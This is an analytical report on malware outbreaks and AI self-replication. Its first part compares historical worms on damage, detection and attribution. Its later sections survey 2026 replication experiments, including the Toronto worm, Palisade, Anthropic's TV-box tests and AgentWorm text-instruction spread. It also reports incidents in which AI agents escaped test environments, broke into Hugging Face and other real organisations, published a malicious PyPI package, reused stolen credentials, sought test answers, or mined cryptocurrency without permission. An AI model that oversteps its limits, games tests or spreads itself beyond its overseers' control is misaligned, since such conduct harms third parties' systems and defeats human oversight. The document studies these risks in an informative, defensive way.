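| Conficker, 2008 | $9 billion | $9.1 billion | Both |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | $8 billion | Both |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $3 billion | $57 billion | Both |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $1 billion | $5.4 billion | Highest only |

"Both" does not always mean that two independent estimates agree. Conficker's two figures probably come from the same estimate, and WannaCry's low figure began as a projection of how high losses could go. The case for NotPetya is stronger, since early disclosures from five companies alone total slightly more than $1 billion in 2021 dollars. The low estimates for Nimda and Slammer reach the threshold only after adjustment for inflation.

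For Melissa, an email virus, the answer depends on which source the person resolving the question trusts. Johansmeyer excluded the FBI's low figure as an outlier because his other estimates ran from $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion. Someone who preferred official sources would have answered no.

The definition of loss can matter as much as the source. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest US companies about $5.4 billion (Fortune, 2024), while Cyence's best estimate of the economic loss was $1.7 billion. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter put insured losses at $300 million to $1 billion, and the modelling firm CyberCube put them at $400 million to $1.5 billion. The outage would therefore exceed a $1 billion threshold on Parametrix's estimate and on Cyence's best estimate, but it might not if the question counted only insured losses. "Economic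 damage" in the Metaculus wording suggests the broader measure, though it leaves open whether customers' losses count.

Stuxnet and Mirai are not among the 24 events. Johansmeyer could include only outbreaks for which he had found a public estimate, so their absence does not show that they did less than $800 million of damage.

### A better source for future events?

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit with roots in the insurance industry, began grading major cyber events in February 2025. It places each event in a category from one to five, based on its financial cost and the share of UK organisations affected, and publishes the estimate behind each grade. In June 2025, it estimated that the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op had cost between £270 million and £440 million, and graded them as a single category 2 event. In October, it estimated that an attack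 on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover had cost £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and placed it in category 3.

For a forecasting question, these estimates are clearly better than figures from list articles because they come from a named body that uses the same scale for each event, and they give a range. The Jaguar Land Rover estimate appeared within two months of the attack and included losses at suppliers and dealers. Even its low end was well above $1 billion, so any figure in the range would have given the same answer.

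However, the estimates come from models that depend on assumptions, such as how long production will take to recover. They also cover only the UK. If a worm spreads worldwide, a British loss above $1 billion would show that the global loss was too, but a smaller British loss would not show whether the global loss had reached $1 billion. NotPetya's largest disclosed losses were at Merck and FedEx, both US companies, so a count of British losses could have missed most of them.

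## Who declared the outbreaks and named their authors, and when?

No organisation is responsible for declaring the start or end of a malware outbreak, whereas the World Health Organization can do so for an international health emergency. Programmers, journalists, companies and officials have made these announcements instead. The Cyber Monitoring Centre grades events, but does so after the damage is done. Nobody is responsible for naming a worm's author either. In the six outbreaks compared below, it took between three days and nearly three years for someone to credibly name an author, and Conficker still has no settled author.

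### Who says that an outbreak has begun?

The first public warning about the Morris worm was a message to a mailing list, *Internet VIRUS alert* (Yee, 1988), sent at 2:28 a.m. on 3 November, when the worm had been running for less than ten hours. Yee wrote that "We are currently under attack from an Internet VIRUS" and listed five sites it had hit. Several sites had already noticed something wrong without recognising an outbreak. Eichin and Rochlis report that staff at MIT's Media Lab mistook the worm for a runaway program of their own and stopped it. Markoff (1988), in *Author of Computer 'Virus' Is Son Of N.S.A. Expert on Data Security*, reported for the *New York Times* that programmers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin spent the night on what they thought was an internal problem.

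Television news told the public about the worm before any official did. A Boston station led its late news with the story on Thursday 3 November. According to a Defense Communications Agency account cited by GAO, users did not know how to report the worm or whom to tell.

Officials held a press briefing at the Pentagon at 5 p.m. on Friday. According to the transcript in the Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (1988), Raymond Colladay, director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created one of the internet's main networks, was confident that the problem had been solved and that the network was immune to further trouble. This was the closest officials came to declaring the outbreak over, but it was premature. At the University of Illinois, staff who thought they had shut the worm out on Thursday night were still struggling with it on Friday afternoon. Colladay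 also said that, as far as he knew, the worm had not spread abroad, but GAO later found that it had reached several overseas sites.

Two credible sources disagreed about whether the worm was out of control. Asked at the briefing whether it had gone further than its author intended, Colladay said he did not know what the author intended. He added, "I don't believe it did get out of hand", because experts had isolated it quickly. The next morning, Markoff wrote that a design error had made the program "replicate madly out of control". Colladay was referring to the defenders' control over the worm, while Markoff was referring to the author's, so a forecasting question that relied on credible sources could have resolved as either yes or no.

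On 8 November, the National Computer Security Center brought together researchers who had fought the worm, and they called for a central body to coordinate future responses. DARPA founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) within about two weeks of the outbreak, with five staff at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call. Its job was to coordinate responses to actual or rumoured attacks and to pass on information about flaws and fixes. GAO notes that CERT could make recommendations but had no authority. Many countries now have similar teams that publish warnings, but these warnings do not formally declare an outbreak, and nobody is required to declare one over.

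Security firms usually made the first announcement in later cases, as VirusBlokAda did with Stuxnet. For Conficker, an industry coalition spoke for the defenders. Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February 2009, 83 days after researchers had recorded the first variant, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's authors. Piscitello recounts that several members had already met in Atlanta on 3 February and discussed how to manage public disclosure. The date of the announcement therefore reflects when the defenders decided to go public rather than a change in the outbreak. The coalition set no end date, and iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that most members expected the group to stay together for as long as the threat remained.

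Governments played a larger part in 2017. NHS England declared a major incident on the afternoon that WannaCry struck. The declaration was about disruption to hospitals, not the number of computers infected worldwide. The main government announcements about both WannaCry and NotPetya came months after the outbreaks and concerned who was to blame.

### The alarm over 1 April 2009

Researchers who analyzed Conficker's variant C found that its code would switch infected machines to the longer list of domain names on 1 April 2009. The press speculated about what the botnet would do on April Fools' Day.

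The date marked a real change in where the machines would look for updates, but nobody could tell from it whether the author would send any. The day passed quietly, and variant E followed six days later. A forecasting question on whether Conficker would receive a new program by 5 April would have resolved no, and a forecaster might have concluded that the threat was empty just before the update arrived.

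Piscitello's table of variants, published in May 2010, dates variant E to 1 April, although other researchers first saw it on 7 April. The error may have arisen because researchers had expected the update on 1 April, as Piscitello also writes.

The deadline gave defenders a reason to hurry. By 30 March, researchers had found a way to identify infected computers over a network, and several widely used scanning tools quickly adopted it. The alarm was a useful warning to owners, but that does not make it good evidence of when an attack would occur.

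### How long each step took

The table counts days from the earliest known spread. "Credible naming" means that a journalist or security firm publicly identified a person, group or government and gave reasons. The next column includes accusations by governments as well as criminal charges, because states rarely face a trial for malware.

| Outbreak and start date | First public report | Credible naming | Official accusation or charge | Conviction or admission |
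|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | Under 1 | 3 | 266 (charge) | 446 |
| Conficker, 21 November 2008 | Under 7 | No settled author | None against an author | None |
| Stuxnet, 22 June 2009 | 360 | 1,075 | About 660 (Iran); no charge | None |
| Mirai, 1 August 2016 | 30 | 170 | 494 (charge) | 494 |
| WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | Under 1 | 10 (a hacking group) | 168 (UK); 220 (US); 482 (charge) | None |
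| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | Under 1 | 3 (a hacking group) | 4 (Ukraine); 233 (UK and US); 1,210 (charge) | None |

Some of the start dates are uncertain. Piscitello says in his introduction that Conficker appeared in October 2008, but his table dates the first variant to 21 November. The earlier date may reflect Microsoft's patch for the underlying flaw, which came out on 23 October. The delays in the Stuxnet row are counted from the version that spread widely. Counting from version 0.5, which dates from November 2007 at the latest, would make each delay at least a year and a half longer.

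There is also reason to be cautious about a victim's early accusations. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within four days, and an Iranian official blamed the United States and Israel for Stuxnet in April 2011. Later evidence supported both accusations, but each came from a government in conflict with those it accused. Someone resolving a question about responsibility at the time might reasonably have waited for another source.

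### Why some authors were easier to name

Morris was identified quickly because he talked and his friends talked to reporters. Markoff had three sources with detailed knowledge of the case. At a Pentagon briefing the evening before Markoff's article appeared, Colladay said it would be "very difficult" to find the person responsible. According to a note to the defence secretary attached to the transcript, the *Times* was about to report that the culprit was the son of a National Computer Security Center employee. The Pentagon had not confirmed his identity.

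Soon afterwards, a Cornell official confirmed that Morris's account held a list of passwords much like the one in the worm, but said it was unclear whether Morris himself had been using the account (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Investigators often trace a program to an account or a computer without proving who was using it. Later that month, the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Virus Suspect's Files Seized by FBI* reported that Morris had told associates he had designed the program, and that he had blamed its rapid copying on a programming error.

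Finding a suspect cannot have taken most of the eight months between those reports and the indictment. One difficulty was that, as GAO noted, no federal statute dealt specifically with viruses and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act left terms such as "access" undefined. It was unclear, for instance, whether a program that merely slowed a computer had prevented its authorised use. The grand jury finally charged Morris with a single count, covering at least six computers in which the federal government had an interest, according to the Associated Press' *Cornell Student Indicted Over Mass Computer Virus* (1989). Markoff's *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network* (1989) reported that it was the first indictment under that part of the law.

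The journalist Brian Krebs spent months comparing the forum posts of "Anna-senpai", the pseudonym of Mirai's author, with other online profiles. In January 2017, he named Paras Jha, a student in New Jersey, partly because the programming skills that Anna-senpai claimed matched those on Jha's professional profile. Jha pleaded guilty that December and admitted that he had released the source code partly to give himself an excuse if police found it on his computers. The timeline differs for each Mirai variant. Antonakakis and colleagues date the arrest of the suspected Deutsche Telekom attacker to 23 February 2017, 89 days after that attack and more than nine months before Jha's plea.

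State secrecy delayed the naming of Stuxnet's creators. The people who knew had security clearances, and Sanger's sources spoke only on condition of anonymity. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility. When a government accuses others of an attack, it may have strong evidence from intelligence work but be unwilling to publish it, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust the accusation.

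False clues can mislead investigators even when they have the program's code. NotPetya demanded a ransom like ordinary criminal malware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files by paying. Stuxnet's code contained a date that some analysts linked to the 1979 execution of a prominent Jewish Iranian. Symantec warned that attackers might want to implicate somebody else, so the date was weak evidence of Israel's involvement, which Sanger's sources later confirmed.

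Conficker's author avoided most of these mistakes. The reward did not lead to a publicly named culprit, and iTnews reports that the Working Group considered its inability to name the author a key failure. Rodney Joffe, one of the group's directors, said no arrests had been made. In June 2011, Ukraine's security service announced action against a fake antivirus ring that it said had used Conficker to cause losses of $72 million. This alleged use fits the worm's earlier behaviour, but the people who used Conficker did not necessarily write it.

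### A challenge to the WannaCry accusation

In December 2017, Thomas Bossert, a White House adviser, publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry but did not publish the technical evidence. Some of the best evidence against a simple attribution had come seven months earlier, when the security firm Flashpoint compared the worm's ransom notes in 28 languages and concluded that whoever wrote them was fluent in Chinese. The Korean note seemed to be a machine translation from English, which would be odd if a Korean speaker had written the original.

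Ten days after the outbreak, Symantec used shared code and equipment to link WannaCry to Lazarus, a hacking group that other investigators had connected with North Korea. But Symantec thought the attack looked more like ordinary crime than a state campaign. Code can pass from one group to another, so the link did not by itself prove that a government had ordered the attack.

The fullest reply came in September 2018, when US prosecutors released a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. In an affidavit of more than 170 pages, an FBI agent traced connections between email accounts, internet addresses and malware used in WannaCry, the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and a theft from Bangladesh's central bank. The agent also said that Park had worked in China for a North Korean front company. Someone with that background, or a colleague, could have written fluent Chinese,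 and a Korean speaker could easily have written a poor Korean note on purpose.

The affidavit does not rely on shared code alone, so it answers the objection about code better than the one about language. It makes a strong case that the same group carried out the three attacks, but a weaker one that Park personally helped to write WannaCry, and no court has tested the claim about Park. North Korea denied any involvement and said that Park did not exist.

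### What happens when a question has a closing date

Suppose a forecasting question about each outbreak resolved yes only if outsiders knew, by its closing date, who had released the program and whether the release was deliberate. The result would depend on the date and the standard of proof. In the table below, "reports" include journalism, technical analysis and government accusations, and "proof" means a conviction or an admission.

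| Outbreak | After 30 days | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Yes on reports; no on proof | Yes on reports; no on proof | Yes on both |
| Conficker | No | No | No |
| Stuxnet | No | No | Yes on reports; no on proof |
| Mirai | No | Yes on reports; no on proof | Yes on both |
| WannaCry | Disputed on reports; no on proof | Yes on reports; no on proof | Yes on reports; no on proof |
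| NotPetya | Disputed on reports; no on proof | Yes on reports; no on proof | Yes on reports; no on proof |

Reports had clearly named a creator for only the Morris worm after 30 days, for four of the six outbreaks after a year, and for five after three years. Stuxnet is narrowly among the five, because Sanger's article appeared three weeks before the three-year limit. There was no proof of who created any of the six within a year, and within three years there was proof only for Morris and Mirai.

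In these answers, "meant to" refers only to whether somebody released the program on purpose. Several answers would be less certain if the rules also required knowing whether the author intended the spread or the damage that followed. Morris refused to speak to a Cornell commission that investigated the worm, so it had to speculate about his motives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*. The commission thought he had probably wanted the worm to spread undetected, and it found that he had made only "minimal efforts" to stop it. His conviction did not settle the question, because the Second Circuit did not require proof that he intended the damage.

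A government can identify the right culprit without knowing whether the culprit foresaw the damage or had finished the worm before releasing it. The White House called NotPetya a "reckless and indiscriminate" attack, which means that Russia disregarded the danger but not necessarily that it foresaw the losses outside Ukraine. WannaCry's use of a fixed domain that anyone could register leaves open the possibility that its authors released it before finishing it.

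A fixed closing date can therefore produce a wrong "no" when evidence arrives late. Suppose a botnet with Mirai's delays first spread on 1 December 2029 and a question closed on 31 December. The first public report would appear on the closing day, and nobody would have credibly named its author until May 2030. Someone applying the rules correctly would have to answer no, although the event had happened in time.

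Question writers can reduce this problem by setting separate deadlines for the event and the evidence. They could require the program to spread by the end of 2029 but accept evidence published until the end of 2032. A three-year wait would have been enough for five of these six outbreaks if reports counted as evidence, but for only two if the question required proof. If nobody had identified the author by then, the question could also resolve as unknown instead of no. A question about Conficker would still resolve as unknown today.

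## How far have AI systems spread by themselves?

By the end of October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that an AI system had spread by itself outside a test network. Several systems had spread on networks that researchers had made easy to break into. Others had broken into real companies' computers, but published accounts of those break-ins do not describe any system copying itself.

An AI system that operates computers, called an AI agent, has two main parts, and a copy may contain only one of them. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that is often many gigabytes and needs powerful hardware to run quickly. The agent program is smaller. It passes information to the model and carries out the model's commands. The agent program can run on a cheap device while the model runs on another machine, but it then depends on that machine, much as a Mirai bot depended on its operator's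 loader to infect new devices.

### The Toronto worm

The most detailed test comes from a team led by University of Toronto researchers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that worked out a separate attack for each machine it found, whereas earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks. The worm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The model was small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

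The researchers released the worm from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and small devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time leaving the worm to run for seven days without human help. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. Copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations, and for seven generations in two of the runs.

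The paper also states that the worm broke into 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70 percent. The higher figure apparently comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses that the worm correctly identified.

The network was much easier to attack than a real one. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. The worm could exploit a variety of weaknesses, but the experiment did not test whether it could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones. The researchers also gave the worm no means of hiding, so a criminal's version might be better at avoiding detection.

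Only 44 percent of attempts to break into a machine succeeded, and the worm spread as far as it did because its copies kept trying. Once it had broken in, it started a working copy 88 percent of the time. Nobody directed the worm during a run, but it made these copies with tools that the researchers had written, because the model made too many errors when it tried to install the software unaided.

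In the main runs, the worm copied its agent program but not its model. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for every copy. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with their own GPU. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm set up both the model and the agent program in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues argue that defenders could not stop such a worm by removing any single machine. The main runs could not test this, because switching off the shared pool would presumably have stopped every copy.

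The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers confirmed that copies were running by inspecting the machines directly, not by reading the worm's logs. The count of 20.4 is therefore more reliable than any published for Conficker or Mirai, but investigators of a real outbreak could not inspect every machine.

The worm also spread slowly, taking a week to reach about 20 machines, whereas Slammer initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. The number of copies rose roughly in a straight line before levelling off, although it should grow exponentially at first if every copy spreads at the same rate. New copies may have added little speed because the easiest machines had already been infected, but a network of 33 machines is too small to show how the worm would grow on a larger one. The worm may have spread even more slowly without the shared GPUs, since it would have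 had to find its own.

The worm's ability to use new information may matter more than its speed. The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given published information about the flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Computer owners had nearly two months to install Microsoft's patch before WannaCry struck, and a worm like this could leave much less time.

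### From single steps to the whole sequence

An earlier British test, RepliBench, scored the steps of replication separately. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, seven leading models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. The institute cautioned that a model that passed every step might still fail to complete the whole sequence.

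In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether AI agents could hack into other computers and copy themselves there. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, success rates rose within 12 months from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's best models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's. The conditions favoured the attacker. The website Live in the Future reports that each target had a GPU able to run a model and ran a web application with a weakness that a competent administrator would have fixed. The researchers told the agents to replicate, and nobody reviewed the agents' commands.

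The 81 percent figure depends heavily on how weak the targets were, so the rise is more informative than the figure itself. Neither company publishes the weights of its best models, so the agents were presumably installing a different model. If so, the test shows that these models can do the work of replication, but not that they could copy themselves out of their owners' data centres.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, studied self-replication on much cheaper hardware. Its report of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, covers three main experiments. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the fullest account of them.

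In the first experiment, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) across all of them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a 100-word paragraph would take more than five minutes. In the second experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a model running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight.

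The third experiment tested spread by placing an agent on one of eight simulated Android devices on an isolated network. Using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 never copied itself. It has 744 billion parameters and was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server. The agent instead installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about one-ninetieth as many parameters, on each device.

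No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that stronger models could also do it. Small models could perform many of the steps but not reliably complete all of them, the difficulty the AI Security Institute had warned about.

The researchers had also left the devices open to anyone on the network, with no password. Kimwolf found many real TV boxes in that condition, so the setup was not entirely artificial, but Anthropic did not test the worm against working security. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) notes that the report treats its results as an upper bound and quotes its statement, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

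| Test | What the system copied | Where its own model ran | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, main runs | Agent program | A shared pool of GPUs | 33 virtual machines, all vulnerable | 20.4 machines on average after seven days |
| Toronto, GPU test | Agent program and model | GPU machines | Machines with GPUs | 22 of 32 attempts |
| Palisade | Presumably a different model | Presumably the companies' computers | Weakly defended machines with GPUs | Up to 81 percent of attempts |
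| Anthropic | A much smaller model | A separate server | Eight simulated devices without passwords | All eight in four of five trials |

The Toronto GPU test came closest to a complete AI system copying itself, but it involved single attempts on suitable machines rather than a week of unaided spread.

### How much could a captured network compute?

A replicator that carried its own model would have to run it on whatever machines it captured. Conventional malware can start within seconds, but Anthropic estimated from the speed of its TV boxes that the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new device, and the 26-billion-parameter model 71 to 150 hours.

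If each copy of a worm produced another every 28 hours and none failed, one copy would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. This is a best case for the worm, since it allows no time for finding devices and assumes that every device can do the work alone. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, which the copies would do at the same time, and suggests that such a fleet would have to stay infected for months or years. Anthropic also expects slow growth, with infections doubling over days, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

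The small amount of computing power a botnet provides may be a bigger obstacle than the speed at which it spreads. Anthropic considered a fleet the size of Kimwolf, which it says had more than two million devices at its peak. If every 15 devices shared one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model, the fleet could run about 133,000 copies. Together they would produce roughly 52,000 tokens a second, which Anthropic equates to the output of about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. Five ordinary servers with eight H100s each could produce as much.

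This comparison suggests that TV boxes are poorly suited to running an AI system, and that a replicator would gain about as much computing power from 40 data-centre GPUs as from two million household devices. Such a system could use cheap devices only to reach other machines, as the Toronto worm did, and keep its models on the few machines able to run them quickly.

Anthropic projects that models with about 30 billion parameters could reach the ability needed to replicate by the end of 2026. It based this on how quickly models of that size have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The projection assumes that general ability predicts the ability to replicate, and that the level required is that of GLM-5.2, as measured in five trials on open devices. A small model that reached that level might still fail against real defences, and would run slowly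 on a TV box.

One result suggests the copies could improve. Scripps News reports that when copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. The Conficker worm, by contrast, changed only when its author issued an update.

### Break-ins on real systems

The best-known incident of 2026 involved many AI agents, but none was reported to have copied itself. In July, agents running on OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's test had presumably started all of these agents, so the figure does not mean that an AI system had spread to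 700 machines.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, also from August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack's last day, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It announced their role on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

The agents' purpose is less clear. The news agency AFP reported that they were apparently looking for the test's answers (*Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets*, ETV Bharat, 2026). METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. On either account, the agents attacked to further the task OpenAI had set, not to spread.

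OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

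In one run, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers download software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems before PyPI's security system removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that scans new packages. The model obtained the company's login details and used them to enter more of its systems.

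The package contained code that the model had written, not the model itself. The malware ran on 15 systems, but the model was not copied to any of them, and Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself out. PyPI's defences stopped the package even though nobody knew that an AI model had made it.

In another incident, a model broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but that did not make it stop. In the remaining incident, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real.

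Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incidents date from April, so they went undetected for about 12 to 16 weeks. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

| Incident | Did a model copy itself? | Who stopped it | Time to detection | Time to disclosure |
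|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None reported | Unclear; OpenAI contained the agents a week later | At most 5 days for the break-in; 9 for OpenAI's role | 5 days for the break-in; 10 for OpenAI's role |
| PyPI package, by July 2026 | No | PyPI, after about an hour | About an hour for the package; date unknown for the model's role | 6 days after Anthropic found it |
| Anthropic's other two incidents, from April 2026 | No | The model itself in one case; nobody known in the other | Up to about 16 weeks | Up to about 17 weeks |

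Live Science reports that researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said in December 2025 that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. A self-replicating program might also use computers without permission, but this agent is not reported to have copied itself.

These delays limit what the lack of a confirmed case can prove. A few agents can evidently break into companies without the victims noticing for months. A system that reached thousands of devices would be harder to miss because its scanning and large downloads would produce visible traffic. The available evidence therefore counts more strongly against a large outbreak than a small one. On 31 October, Bonifacic (2026) still treated self-replicating AI as a future threat in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

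### Amodei's forecast and the replies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a forecast much more alarming than his company's later experiments could support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, comparable to Johansmeyer's total for 24 major cyber events since 1998.

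Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, explains that Amodei had in mind a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. The period Amodei gave runs from March to September 2027. He was describing what agents might be able to do, not predicting that they would do it, so he would not be proved wrong if no such botnet appeared by then.

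Security specialists disagreed about Anthropic's October report. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Other sceptics argued that models were too large to move efficiently and could not find enough computing power. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more concerned, because there might be no single point at which to stop a worm that improvised its attacks and ran on many devices.

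Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Geo News that the likelihood was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed" (*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026).

The sceptics' argument about computing power is strong for household devices, as Anthropic's own figure of 40 GPUs shows. It is weaker for company networks that contain GPUs, where the Toronto worm could install its model in most attempts. Neither team's results come close to supporting a takeover of the entire internet. Amodei's swarm would presumably need models much larger than household devices can hold, so the October experiments are only indirect evidence for his forecast.

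The source of the evidence is another reason for caution. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work, though he found it unsurprising and in line with similar research. AFP also reports that influential figures in the White House and Silicon Valley accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of stoking fear to protect their market position. Such a motive would be a reason to check the experiments, but it would not make them wrong, and the Toronto team reached similar conclusions about small models with a different design.

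Chandrasekaran considered people who use AI to improve their attacks a bigger current threat than AI systems acting on their own. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports that two days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and surveillance. A person could also release an AI worm on purpose and might then lose control of it, as Morris did with his worm, even if the AI system had never escaped from a laboratory.

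## Which malware measures still work for AI systems?

A count of infected machines can show how far an AI system has spread, but not how many copies of it are running. The Slammer worm was small and self-contained, so every machine it infected held a complete copy. An AI system combines a model, written instructions, and an agent program that carries out the model's commands. Any one of these can spread without the others. Most malware measures therefore need a new definition of a copy, and a few stop being useful.

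### Three ways to spread

| What spreads | One working copy | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, with an agent program | A running model that can direct an agent program | The owner of each machine |
| An agent program that calls a hosted model | A running program with a working key | The model's provider, or the owner of each machine |
| Text instructions | An agent that saves the text, follows it and passes it on | The owner of each agent; sometimes a model provider or messaging service |

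*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), Anthropic's report on TV boxes, describes a worm whose weights become part of the malware, so nobody could switch off all its copies from one place. But such a worm might download its weights from a public site instead of sending them from victim to victim, and the site's operator could then slow it by blocking the download.

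A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet with a key, so a worm that used such a model could be very small. The essay *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents that run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model operate a computer. A few text files define each agent, so it can reproduce by copying them. The essay acknowledges that such agents depend more on outside resources. If a provider cancels a key, every copy using it stops, although some copies may hold other keys.

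Attackers already use stolen keys. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used them to attack several victims before the company disrupted the activity. The case shows how a provider can intervene, but because a person ran the campaign, it doesn't show whether a worm could survive the intervention.

Text instructions can spread between agents that other people are already running. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentWorm* on OpenClaw agents in isolated networks. They counted an agent as infected only if it met all three conditions in the table. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63 percent of attacks succeeded. The longest chains of infection reached five steps, and chains broke mainly because the models garbled the text when passing it on. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but the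 researchers found that hardly anyone had switched on the controls that would have worked.

A single outbreak can mix these arrangements. In the Toronto worm's design, infected machines with GPUs run the model for copies on weaker machines. Those copies depend on a hosted model, but the host is another infected machine, so no company can cut off their access by canceling a key.

### Verdicts on eight measures

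| Measure | What it showed about malware | What it would show about an AI system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected machines | How far a program had spread | Machines reached, not copies running | Useful if the count states its unit |
| Distinct owners | How many people or organisations it had reached | Whether it had spread beyond one company or laboratory | Useful as an extra condition |
| Doubling time | Early speed of spread | Mostly the speed of the hardware and of each break-in | Weak |
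| Survival after a takedown | Whether machines stayed infected | Whether any copy can still act | Useful only with evidence of new activity |
| Independence from a command server | Whether copies needed orders | Whether copies need a model run by somebody else | The best test of whether defenders can stop it centrally |
| Outside halt | Whether someone other than the author could stop it | The same | Good evidence of defender control only |
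| Damage | Losses, on one of several definitions | Losses from any attack that used AI | Poor |
| Attribution | Who wrote or released it | Which model acted, who released it and whether anyone meant to | Poor when there is a deadline |

### How many copies do 50 machines hold?

Anthropic's researchers needed 15 TV boxes to run one copy of a 26-billion-parameter model. Fifty infected boxes could therefore run three copies, so the 50 devices that *AI Warning Signs* specifies might contain only three working AI systems. Running 50 copies would require 750 boxes.

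Even three copies may be too high an estimate, because all 15 boxes in a group have to work at the same time. If each box is online 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a group with no spares is complete only 46 percent of the time (0.95^15). Counting every machine seen over several days also overstates how many are online at once. On average, about 27 percent of the Torpig machines seen over ten days were online at once. At that rate, 13 of the 50 boxes would be online, too few for a single copy. TV boxes may stay on longer than Torpig's computers did, so the share online could be higher.

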